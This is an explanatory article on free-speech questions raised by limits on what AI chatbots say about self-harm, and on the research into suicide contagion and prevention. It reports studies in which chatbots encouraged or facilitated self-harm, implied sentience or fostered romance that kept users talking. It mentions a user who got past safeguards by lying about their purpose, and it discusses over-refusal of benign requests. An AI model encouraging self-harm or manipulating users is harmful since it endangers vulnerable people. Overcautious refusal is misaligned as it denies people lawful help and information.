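# Free speech and protective limits on what AI chatbots may say about self-harm

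## What limits are placed on chatbot talk about self-harm, and why is free speech involved?

A chatbot is a computer program that carries on a conversation, usually in writing. The ones most people use, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce new text in reply to a user. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, use the same technology for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. People talk to all of these chatbots about their private lives, and some people bring up self-harm, a term that covers suicide, attempted suicide and deliberate self-injury without intent to die.

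Companies limit what their chatbots may write about self-harm, and some US states now impose their own limits. A company or state rule is a protective limit if its purpose is to keep users safe. But self-harm is also a subject of medicine, literature and politics, so a rule about it will inevitably affect much speech that endangers nobody.

### How a chatbot produces a reply, and where a limit can go

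ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted responses, so a sentence could be kept out of its output by leaving it out of the script. Language models instead generate their replies word by word. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, developers first train the model on massive collections of text to predict the next word, then use human feedback to adjust it, rewarding the kinds of reply that people prefer. In use, the model takes in the conversation so far, computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Nobody at the company reads the reply before the user does. Developers can make a dangerous reply unlikely or try to intercept it, but they can't rule it out by removing it from a script.

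The earliest limits come from training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and to shift into supportive language. A later method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, trains the model to give a partial or general answer where a detailed one could be unsafe, so it has an option between full compliance and flat refusal. OpenAI acknowledges that the effect of training can wear off over a very long conversation, so a model that pointed to a helpline at the start may later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

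Written instructions also set limits. Before a conversation on Claude's website begins, the model receives a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that Anthropic says includes guidance on sensitive subjects. OpenAI publishes a longer rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it intends its models to behave and ranks the rules by authority. The rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" is at the highest level, called root, so neither users nor businesses building on OpenAI's model can override it. The more general advice on supporting people who discuss their mental health is only a default and can be changed on request. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18, with stronger guardrails when a conversation turns risky.

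A company can also run a separate filter. Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans the conversation and flags possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act). OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that violate the model's safety training, but admits that some got through because the classifiers underestimated their severity. Every classifier triggers at a certain level of suspicion. Lowering that threshold would block more harmful replies but, other things equal, also more harmless ones.

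The response after the filter triggers matters at least as much as the filter. The mildest response is a crisis referral, a message that directs the user to a crisis line, a clinician or another person. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to 988, the national call and text line, and people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans. Claude may show a banner with helplines and, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, a short safety plan for the user to fill in. The user can continue the conversation below the banner.

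A far more drastic limit is to end the conversation. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compares the large developers' published policies. It reports that when Gemini classified a message as very likely to concern self-harm, it redirected the user to crisis resources and did not continue. Under OpenAI's rulebook, by contrast, the assistant should never change the subject or quit. Saltz and Leibowicz agree with the clinical objection that cutting someone off in a crisis may amount to abandonment, even with a telephone number on the screen.

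Finally, a company can alert a person. In May 2026 OpenAI began to let adults nominate a friend or relative to be notified. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the nominee must first accept. If automated monitoring then detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the situation. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notice that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, and Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did so in early 2026. An alert doesn't remove anything from the chatbot's output, but it may change what the user is willing to type. Many people already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalization.

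### Six kinds of talk

"Talk about self-harm" lumps together conversations that have little in common apart from vocabulary.

| Kind of talk | An example |
|---|---|
| Encouragement | A chatbot agrees with a despairing user that nothing will ever improve. |
| Help with a method | A user asks for instructions, and the chatbot supplies them. |
| Disclosure of suicidal ideation | A user writes that thoughts of suicide have come back this week and that nobody else knows. |
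| Prevention and health information | A mother asks what she should lock away at home while her son is at risk. |
| Fiction and history | A student wants help with an essay on the last act of *Romeo and Juliet*. |
| Debate about assisted dying | A voter asks for the best arguments on each side of a bill to legalize it. |

Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that urges a user toward suicide or explains how to do it, and most protective limits start with those cases. But a rule against encouragement and instructions has to be applied to text, and the text of the other conversations can look much the same. The mother is asking about means of self-harm because she is attempting means restriction, which clinicians recommend as part of an ordinary safety plan, yet a filter that flags questions about means may block her. A persuasive case for assisted dying could be mistaken for encouragement under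 a loosely worded ban on "promoting" suicide. The student's essay has to discuss two teenage suicides.

The user's intent would separate these cases, but a chatbot has only the user's words. Anthropic classifies its test messages as clearly dangerous, benign or ambiguous, and the ambiguous group includes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. OpenAI wants its model to respond protectively when context strongly suggests a danger that the user has not stated. That is sensible, since people in crisis often hint, but it also means that the model can give a helpline number instead of answering an everyday question because of the sentence before the question.

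Some rules deliberately cover more than users' own risk of self-harm. Anthropic explains in its published protocol on suicide and self-harm that its detection system is also designed to detect users who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. Because detection triggers only a banner, it restricts the novelist and the worried friend very little. It would restrict both much more if it ended the conversation. How much a rule limits speech therefore depends on what the chatbot does when the rule applies, as well as on how much the rule covers.

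Over-refusal, which means declining or diverting a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one, is not inevitable. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude Opus 4.5 model refused only 0.075% of benign requests about self-harm. The company wrote the test requests and sent each as a single message with no earlier conversation, so the figure is weaker evidence about ambiguous requests, which are the subject of most of the debate.

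### The two concerns

The case for limits begins with how people use chatbots. The Congressional Research Service lists unlimited availability and freedom from human judgment among the attractions of AI companionship. The same features make a bad reply dangerous, since people can turn to a chatbot at any hour, usually with nobody else present to notice if the reply makes things worse. Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, so a chatbot may be the only help within reach for some users. They add that a person can move toward crisis, or back from it, within one conversation. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, rejects the idea that the free-speech tradition protects chatbot output. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), he described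 that output as statistical correlation that communicates no person's thoughts.

Critics of broad limits worry about the effect on other people who use the same words, and about what the person in crisis could lose. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Bloomberg that users have a freedom to receive information, and that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could dictate which political views chatbots may express. FIRE, a free-speech organization, adds that writing a prompt is also communication. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh cited *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticizes teenage suicide. He does not think a jury should decide whether that portrayal was unreasonable, since only a tiny fraction of any audience acts on such a work.

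The play is a good test for a rule about fiction, but it is less useful for judging a conversation in which the text addresses one reader's own life and adapts to each reply. But someone who confides in a chatbot and receives only a refusal loses lawful speech and may also lose help, so the stricter rule is not always safer.

### Company rules and state rules

A user whom ChatGPT refuses to answer has no First Amendment claim against OpenAI. That amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech only against government, and OpenAI is a private company. The text names Congress, and courts also apply it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) explains that liberal thought has traditionally treated free speech as a right against government interference.

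The Constitution may even protect the company's rule. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies make their own expressive choices when they apply their standards to the posts in a feed. If that reasoning carries over to chatbots, a state that ordered OpenAI to discuss suicide more freely could violate OpenAI's rights. Brown notes that some philosophers think this leaves too much power in private hands, and that the largest platforms have a moral duty to respect their users' expression. An American court could not enforce that duty as a First Amendment right.

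In practice, private and public rules overlap. A legislature can require a company to adopt a protocol, and the company then writes the details. Lawsuits also involve the state, because a court that awards damages is using state power. That is why Character.AI raised the First Amendment against families who allege that its chatbots harmed their children. The best-known suits alleging this kind of harm are *Garcia*, against Character.AI, and *Raine*, against OpenAI.

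### How US courts test a law that limits speech

All of this assumes that chatbot output counts as speech, which US courts have not settled. In *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, Navaroli (2026) found lawyers and scholars sharply divided. If it does count, a court first asks whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on chatbots discussing suicide would be content-based, while a cap on the volume of street loudspeakers would not, because it applies whatever people say through them. Judges are even warier of a law that favors one viewpoint, such as one that let chatbots argue against assisted dying but never for it.

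Content-based laws ordinarily face strict scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* explains that the government must prove such a law serves a compelling interest by the least speech-restrictive means. Few laws pass this test. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, in March 2026, the Supreme Court held 8–1 that lower courts should have applied it to Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, as applied to a counselor who only talks with her clients. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices sent the case back and strongly hinted that the ban would fail. Colorado had presented its law as a protection for young people's health, so the decision matters to anyone drafting a rule about supportive conversation, although it concerned a human professional with views of her own rather than a chatbot.

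Intermediate scrutiny is a milder test that requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts use it mainly for laws that restrict speech without regard to its content or burden it only incidentally. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to uphold a Texas law that makes pornography websites check their visitors' ages.

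Government may punish speech in an unprotected category for its content without passing strict scrutiny. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026) gives obscenity and child pornography as examples. Fraud is another, so a state can punish a seller for lying to a customer. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, told Bloomberg that chatbot output may be speech and still be incitement or a threat. Speech about self-harm is not itself an unprotected category, so a state would have to show that a particular kind of output, such as direct encouragement, belongs in a recognized category, or else defend its law under one of the two tests.

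A law can also interfere with speech by requiring it, which is known as compelled speech. The classic example is a Florida statute that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1974. According to the law-firm note *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026), California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to notify users that they are talking to an AI. That requirement also compels speech, as would a statute that put a helpline number into every reply about suicide. Courts tend to accept a short factual notice more readily than an order to publish somebody else's opinions.

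## Does talk about suicide cause harm or prevent it?

Talk about suicide can do either, depending on what is said. Suicides rise after the media report a celebrity's suicide, while stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis seem to reduce suicidal ideation slightly in vulnerable readers. Most of this research concerns newspapers, films and questionnaires. Applying it to chatbots takes some care, because a chatbot writes for one person and replies to what that person says.

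### Imitation after media coverage

Researchers call a rise in suicides after media coverage of suicide the Werther effect. The name comes from the hero of a 1774 novel by Goethe, whose suicide young men across Europe reportedly imitated. More than 150 studies have tested for the effect. Most compare the number of suicides in a region before and after a report appears, so nobody knows whether the people who died had seen it.

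In 2020, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled this research in a meta-analysis, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*. They found 31 suitable studies and based their main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias. All the studies counted deaths within two months of a non-fictional report.

| What the media reported | What the studies counted | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Studies |
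|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 14 |
| The method the celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 11 |
| Suicide in general, per additional article | All suicides | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 5 |

A rate ratio compares the suicide rate after the coverage with the rate expected without it, so 1.13 means a 13% rise. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies found 2.6 additional suicides per million people in the month after reports of a celebrity's suicide.

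The result about methods matters most for chatbots, and it is hard to explain without imitation, which accounts for both the rise in total suicides and the clustering of additional deaths around the method in the news. Something else, such as a recession around the time of the celebrity's death, could have raised the total but wouldn't explain the clustering. Some people who would have died anyway may have switched to that method, but switching wouldn't have raised the total.

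General coverage of suicide had no detectable effect, but it could still have one. The median study of general coverage followed the population for only one day. The result is per article, so a 0.8% rise, the top of the confidence interval, would compound to about 8% over ten articles. General coverage also mixes accounts that may do harm with accounts that may protect people, and their effects could cancel out.

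Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority point to a real causal relationship between media coverage and suicide. Journalists in several countries have nonetheless resisted guidelines on reporting suicide because they find the evidence too weak, and a review of 55 studies by the criminologist Steven Stack found an apparent Werther effect in only 36% of the results. But Stack counted each result only as showing an effect or not, and a small study can easily miss a 13% rise. The 2020 meta-analysis found signs of publication bias (studies that find nothing are less likely to be published), so the true rises may be somewhat smaller than 13% and 30%. Bias is unlikely to account for the whole effect, because the additional deaths closely follow the reported method.

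### Stories of people who coped

The opposite of the Werther effect is called the Papageno effect, after the bird-catcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who despairs and plans to end his life until three boys remind him that he has another option. The first study of it, an observational one published in 2010, linked news items about people who had survived a suicidal crisis to a small decrease in suicides.

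Later researchers ran randomized trials, which are better at showing cause and effect. In one, some participants read a newspaper article about a man who had come through a suicidal crisis with help from a crisis line. The others read an article by the same journalist, with the same pictures, about residents annoyed by a local infrastructure project. For *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) obtained the individual data from eight such trials, with 2,350 participants in Austria and Australia.

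Their main analysis covered 569 people from six of the trials who were already vulnerable. Three trials counted people as vulnerable if their suicidal ideation at the start was above the median, and the other three used signs such as a suicide attempt in the past year or symptoms of depression. Those who saw a recovery story ended up with suicidal ideation 0.22 standard deviations lower than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a recovery story had less suicidal ideation than about 59% of the control group, compared with 50% if the stories had no effect.

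That benefit is small and fragile. Across all participants, the difference shrank to 0.06, which could easily be chance. When the researchers added stories told by doctors and peers, the difference among vulnerable people fell to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. Half of the trials measured the outcome immediately after the story, and none measured it more than four weeks later. The researchers had also planned to report vulnerable and other participants side by side, but after registering the study they made the vulnerable group the main analysis. The change was sensible because suicide prevention is mostly about that group, but it makes a borderline result less convincing.

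The same meta-analysis found no clear effect on people's willingness to seek help. But a newer experiment, *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025), reports that posts on hope, healing and recovery reduced suicidal thoughts and increased people's intention to seek help if they had such thoughts. It used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), so the result may not hold for the wider public.

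Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) write in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* that stories about coping can prevent suicides. The pooled trials support a weaker claim, because they measured suicidal thoughts rather than deaths. But they do answer the practical question for chatbots of whether vulnerable readers are safer if nobody mentions suicide. On average, vulnerable people who read about someone else's suicidal crisis and recovery did slightly better than people who read about something unrelated.

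### Asking someone about suicide

Ethics committees, researchers and clinicians have long worried that asking directly about suicide might plant the idea. *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), a randomized trial by Gould and colleagues, tested this in high schools ("iatrogenic" means caused by the care itself). During a two-day screening program, one group of students answered questions about suicide and the other did not. PsychiatryOnline reported that among students with depression, 18.9% of those who had been asked the questions expressed suicidal ideation, compared with 23.8% of those who had not. Gould thought being asked may have been a relief.

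Studies of other groups suggest the same. *Asking About Suicide Doesn't Trigger Suicidal Ideation* (Shaughnessy, 2012) summarizes a trial by Crawford and colleagues in which six questions about suicide did not make depressed adults in primary care more likely to feel that life was not worth living. The National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study that repeatedly screened children aged 8 to 12, who may be more suggestible, and found no harm, whether or not the children had a history of suicidal thoughts.

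Three groups of reviewers have pooled the research, and none found that asking people about suicide does harm. *On the iatrogenic risk of assessing suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann) found no significant ill effects across 13 studies. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) found small benefits across 18 studies, with suicidal ideation falling by 0.13 standard deviations and the odds of suicidal behavior about 29% lower. Adolescents' suicidal ideation fell nearly twice as much as adults'. However, the questions may not have caused the fall in ideation, because it was measured by comparing people before and after they were asked, and people who feel very bad often feel better later anyway.

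Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues avoided that problem by pooling eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide with people who were not. They found no significant effect, good or bad, on suicidal behavior, self-injury without intent to die, or distress, but they want more high-quality trials before anyone firmly rules out harm. So there is good evidence that asking is safe, but weaker evidence that it helps.

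This evidence supports a chatbot asking a direct question, such as "Are you thinking about suicide?", when a user seems to be in danger. But participants in these studies answered questions from a questionnaire or an interviewer, and the questions stopped when the assessment ended. A trial of six questions can't show whether it is safe for a user to talk to a chatbot about dying for hours every night.

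### What happens when people confide in chatbots

Many people already use chatbots for emotional help. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health, and another in which 13% of US teenagers reported using generative AI for emotional support. These figures don't show whether the practice helps people.

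The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, which Moore and colleagues also cite. US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using it than people on a waiting list. That is a weak comparison, since almost any attention may be better than none. Therabot, which researchers built and tested for therapy, is also a different product from a general-purpose chatbot. In other studies, readers often couldn't tell chatbots' replies from therapists' and rated the chatbots' replies as more empathetic, but a reply can seem kind to a reader and still be bad for the person who receives it.

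In a survey-based preprint from August 2026, people's intention to seek help from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts appeared largely unconnected to their intention to seek it from other people. This finding supports neither the hope that chatbots lead people toward human help nor the fear that they replace it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites the preprint, which some of the same researchers wrote.

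Moore and colleagues report that Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But case notes record a clinician's impression and rarely include the conversation with the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. All of the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had worked out how to travel faster than light. Some participants answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. One of the 19 died by suicide. Only four gave their age, all between 30 and 55, so the results may not apply to teenagers.

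The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers drew up 28 labels for what a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to have feelings. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each label fit each message, given the three messages before it. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. That is too unreliable for the most serious category, so two researchers read all 81 messages that the model had labeled as suicidal thoughts and kept 69. They did not check the rest of the logs by hand, so they may have missed users who only hinted at suicide.

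After those 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases. In 56.4% it discouraged self-harm or gave a crisis referral, sometimes in addition to acknowledging the feelings. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The study had no code for ignoring a disclosure, so it doesn't show how often that happened. In some of the 43.6% of cases without discouragement or a referral, the chatbot may still have responded sympathetically.

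These percentages are not failure rates for chatbots in general. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm, so they would have missed users whom a chatbot had calmed down and sent to a doctor. With only 69 messages, one user's worst week could also change the percentages considerably. And 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is several generations old. In September 2026, all 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested with simulated users recommended outside help after a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. But because one authentic case is enough, the logs do prove that a widely used chatbot with safety training sometimes encouraged or facilitated self-harm after a real person had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

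Another result suggests that what chatbots write about subjects other than self-harm may also be dangerous. When a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Conversations also lasted over 50% longer after the chatbot had implied that it was sentient. Perhaps such messages keep people talking, or perhaps the people who exchange them are already deeply attached. If the messages do keep people talking, a rule that covers only talk about self-harm would miss part of the problem.

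### Why causation is hard to establish

People talk to chatbots about suicide because they are already in distress, which raises the risk of suicide with or without a chatbot. If researchers found more suicides among people who confide in chatbots than among people who don't, the difference might exist only because those who confide were already at higher risk. Researchers could adjust for diagnoses and past attempts, but not easily for how distressed someone was when they opened the app.

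A randomized trial would solve this problem, but it would have to be very large, because suicide is rare even among people at high risk. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. To detect a 13% rise in that rate, the size of the rise after a celebrity's suicide, researchers would need to follow about 27,000 high-risk people in each group for two years (assuming 80% power and a 5% significance level). They also could not ethically assign anyone to a chatbot they suspected of encouraging suicide. Trials can measure suicidal ideation instead, as the research on recovery stories does, but most people with suicidal ideation never die by suicide.

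Lawsuits can't fill the gap. In November 2025 alone, two legal organizations filed seven suits against OpenAI, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The allegations about what the chatbot wrote may all be accurate, but lawsuits include only people who came to harm, and usually only those whose families discovered the conversations and found a lawyer willing to take the case.

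Lawsuits and testimonials can't show whether a chatbot prevents more suicides than it contributes to. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has ten million users, and without it their suicide rate would be 10 per 100,000 a year. If the chatbot made no difference, 1,000 of them would die by suicide each year, and some would have talked to it beforehand. If it prevented 200 of those deaths and contributed to 50 others, 850 people would die. Lawyers could bring 50 well-founded cases, but nobody could identify the 200 people it had saved. If it instead prevented 50 deaths and contributed to 200 others, 1,150 people would die, and the public would still see only deaths and lawsuits. Testimonials are biased in the opposite direction because only survivors can write them.

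Suicide also rarely has a single cause, so it is usually more useful to ask whether a chatbot contributed to a death alongside other factors. A chat log can show that a chatbot gave dangerous information or discouraged a user from telling a relative, and when, but not what the person would have done if the reply had been different. The parties in the lawsuits therefore dispute causation even when they agree on the text.

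Research on the Werther effect avoids the problem of who seeks out talk about suicide, because news of a celebrity's suicide reaches a whole population on a known date. Chatbot companies also change their models and safeguards on known dates, so they could get better evidence by comparing signs of crisis among users before and after. The companies hold most of the data, and Moore and colleagues recommend that they share anonymized records of harmful and borderline events with independent researchers and health authorities, and publish their safety experiments whatever the results.

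### What this means for the six kinds of talk

The case against *help with a method* is the strongest. If deaths by a particular method rise after news reports that merely mention it, there is good reason to fear the effect of giving detailed instructions to someone who asks for them. The 30% figure comes from coverage of celebrity suicides and doesn't carry over to chatbots. But none of the research here suggests that giving people methods protects them, so little would be lost by withholding instructions.

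*Encouragement* is harder to study because a trial would be unethical. It does appear in the logs, and Moore and colleagues, whose team includes a psychiatrist, warn that indulging fantasies about suicide may make things worse. The evidence is thinner than many people assume. It is enough to justify a company's rule against encouragement, since no one has identified a benefit to encouragement, but not to estimate how many deaths such a rule prevents.

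When someone discloses suicidal thoughts, the evidence favors talking about them. Asking about suicide does not appear to increase suicidal thoughts, and this research does not support having a chatbot change the subject or end the conversation. Researchers have not settled how long the conversation should last or whether a chatbot should be the one having it. A chatbot stays closest to what they have tested when it asks a direct question, listens and tries to involve another person.

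The evidence also favors *prevention and health information*. Guidelines for journalists recommend that reports on suicide explain where to get help and include a message of hope. A filter that blocks every passage containing the word "suicide" would therefore remove information that suicide prevention organizations ask newspapers to print. The support for answering the mother who wants to know what to lock away comes from clinical practice in means restriction, not from studies of media coverage.

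The evidence on *fiction and history* is less clear. The 2020 meta-analysis left out fiction, even though the Werther effect is named after a character in a novel. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) treats fiction separately, but it examines entertainment media, which are finished works with an audience. The risk to a student analyzing *Romeo and Juliet* or a novelist drafting a scene with a chatbot is hard to infer from studies of viewers.

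There is almost no evidence on whether debate about assisted dying causes or prevents harm. Studies of general coverage may include some articles about it, but the meta-analysis does not separate them out, and an argument over a bill has little in common with a report of a celebrity's suicide. The Werther effect therefore doesn't justify a company's refusal to give voters the arguments on both sides.

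## What do chatbots and their makers' rules do today?

Most of the large AI companies forbid their chatbots to help users harm themselves and want them to direct a user in danger to other people for help. The companies disagree about what else a chatbot may say, and it is hard to tell from their written rules what a chatbot will do once a user turns down that help.

### What the companies forbid and allow

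Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public documents of the largest developers in February 2026. The table summarizes five of them.

| Company | What it tries to prevent | What a user at risk should get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Empathy, calming exercises, a crisis referral and a continued conversation |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Agreeing with a user's hopeless thoughts | A banner with crisis resources |
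| Google (Gemini) | Output about dangerous activities, including self-harm | Redirection to crisis resources, with no further conversation |
| Meta (Llama) | Use of its models for self-harm | Whatever protections the outside developer turns on |
| xAI (Grok) | Promoting or facilitating harm to human life, including the user's own | Crisis resources, though reportedly not every time |

Meta leaves most of the decision to the outside developers who build products on its Llama models. It offers them Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, which they can use to block dangerous replies or leave off. Two apps that run on the same model may therefore treat the same question in opposite ways. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did not mention self-harm in its terms of use. The comparison leaves out companion chatbots such as Character.AI, so it can't show whether products built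 for emotional attachment have stricter or looser rules.

OpenAI's rulebook includes sample replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. The approved reply acknowledges the user's pain, suggests talking to someone they trust and gives crisis lines. OpenAI marks three other replies as violations. One tells the user to be positive because life has so much to offer. Another says the chatbot is uncomfortable and suggests changing the subject. The third says the chatbot isn't a therapist, advises the user to find one and gives the number of a crisis line.

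When a user asks for a method of self-harm, the chatbot refuses, refers them to a crisis service and offers to keep listening. The choice is harder when a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday object that also has dangerous uses. The approved reply offers support and doesn't answer the question. That is probably the right choice, but a user who needed the object to move house would have to ask again.

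Adults get more freedom on some subjects than on self-harm. Under OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, for example, the model mostly avoids flirtatious talk by default but should provide it if an adult asks. An adult can't get instructions for suicide by asking, but can get help writing a story that depicts a suicide. These two rules are compatible because a story rarely needs accurate instructions. A novelist can describe a character's despair and the family's grief without explaining how the character died.

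The rule also has to work when users lie. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a writer's account of getting past a chatbot's safeguards during a suicidal crisis by giving a false reason for the question. If the rule depended on the user's stated purpose, anyone could satisfy it by inventing one. Withholding the dangerous detail from everybody avoids this problem. Most novelists lose very little by this, but a medical historian loses more because OpenAI's general rule against detailed steps for harmful activities makes no exception for historical questions.

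Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also taken earlier conversations into account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when it has a serious concern. A question that looks ordinary on its own may get a more guarded answer because of something the user wrote in another conversation. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%, though this figure doesn't show how often the model still fails.

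The rules have changed little in the past year. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended its self-harm section to cover delusions and mania in October 2025, and added a rule that the assistant must support users' ties with other people. Neither the notes on the August 2026 revision nor OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists a change to the self-harm rule.

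### When a company tells another person

OpenAI will alert a trusted contact about an adult ChatGPT user only if the user has chosen one. It tries to have trained staff review each case within an hour and admits that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. Parents can also receive alerts about a teenager whose account they have linked to their own.

The chatbot itself isn't supposed to call anyone. In one example in OpenAI's rulebook, a user is frightened by a stranger lingering outside the house at night. OpenAI wants the assistant to advise calling the emergency services, but it calls a reply "overstepping" if the assistant says it is contacting the police.

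Clinicians can also use a warm handoff, in which they put the patient directly in touch with the next person who can help. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. In early 2026, they knew of no company that did anything similar for users at risk of self-harm. A trusted contact is closer to a warm handoff than a helpline number is, but only for users who chose a contact in advance.

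According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company responds to self-harm with support and crisis resources, but may revoke the access of someone who appears to be planning violence against others. The difference makes sense because losing access could leave a person in crisis more alone.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first figure represents about 1.2 million people, as Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) reported.

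These are estimates of what users wrote, not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable. The same person may appear in many weeks, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would badly overstate the yearly total.

Because few users are in danger, even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 1.2 million of 800 million users are in danger, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people in danger and 8 million who were not, so about seven in eight flags would be mistaken. The error rates are invented, but they show why the response to a flag matters. Showing eight million people a helpline banner by mistake would be a minor nuisance,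 while ending eight million harmless conversations would seriously restrict speech.

OpenAI also tested its model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated scoring found that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. But clinicians who judged replies to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no company can write a standard that satisfies all of them.

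### What chatbots do after a user declines help

Most people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide don't call it, and those with the worst symptoms are often the most reluctant to get help. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a user declines a crisis referral.

They ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user opened with one of 15 statements adapted from the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess risk. Five statements expressed a passive wish to be dead, five active suicidal thoughts, and five an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by writing "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The exchange continued until a reply contained no such recommendation or the user had refused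 ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history.

The researchers counted any suggestion to contact a person or service, or to be near someone, as a referral. Every conversation contained a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. Nearly all first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line.

The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after it was refused. The average number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but 27.4% of all conversations still included a referral after the tenth.

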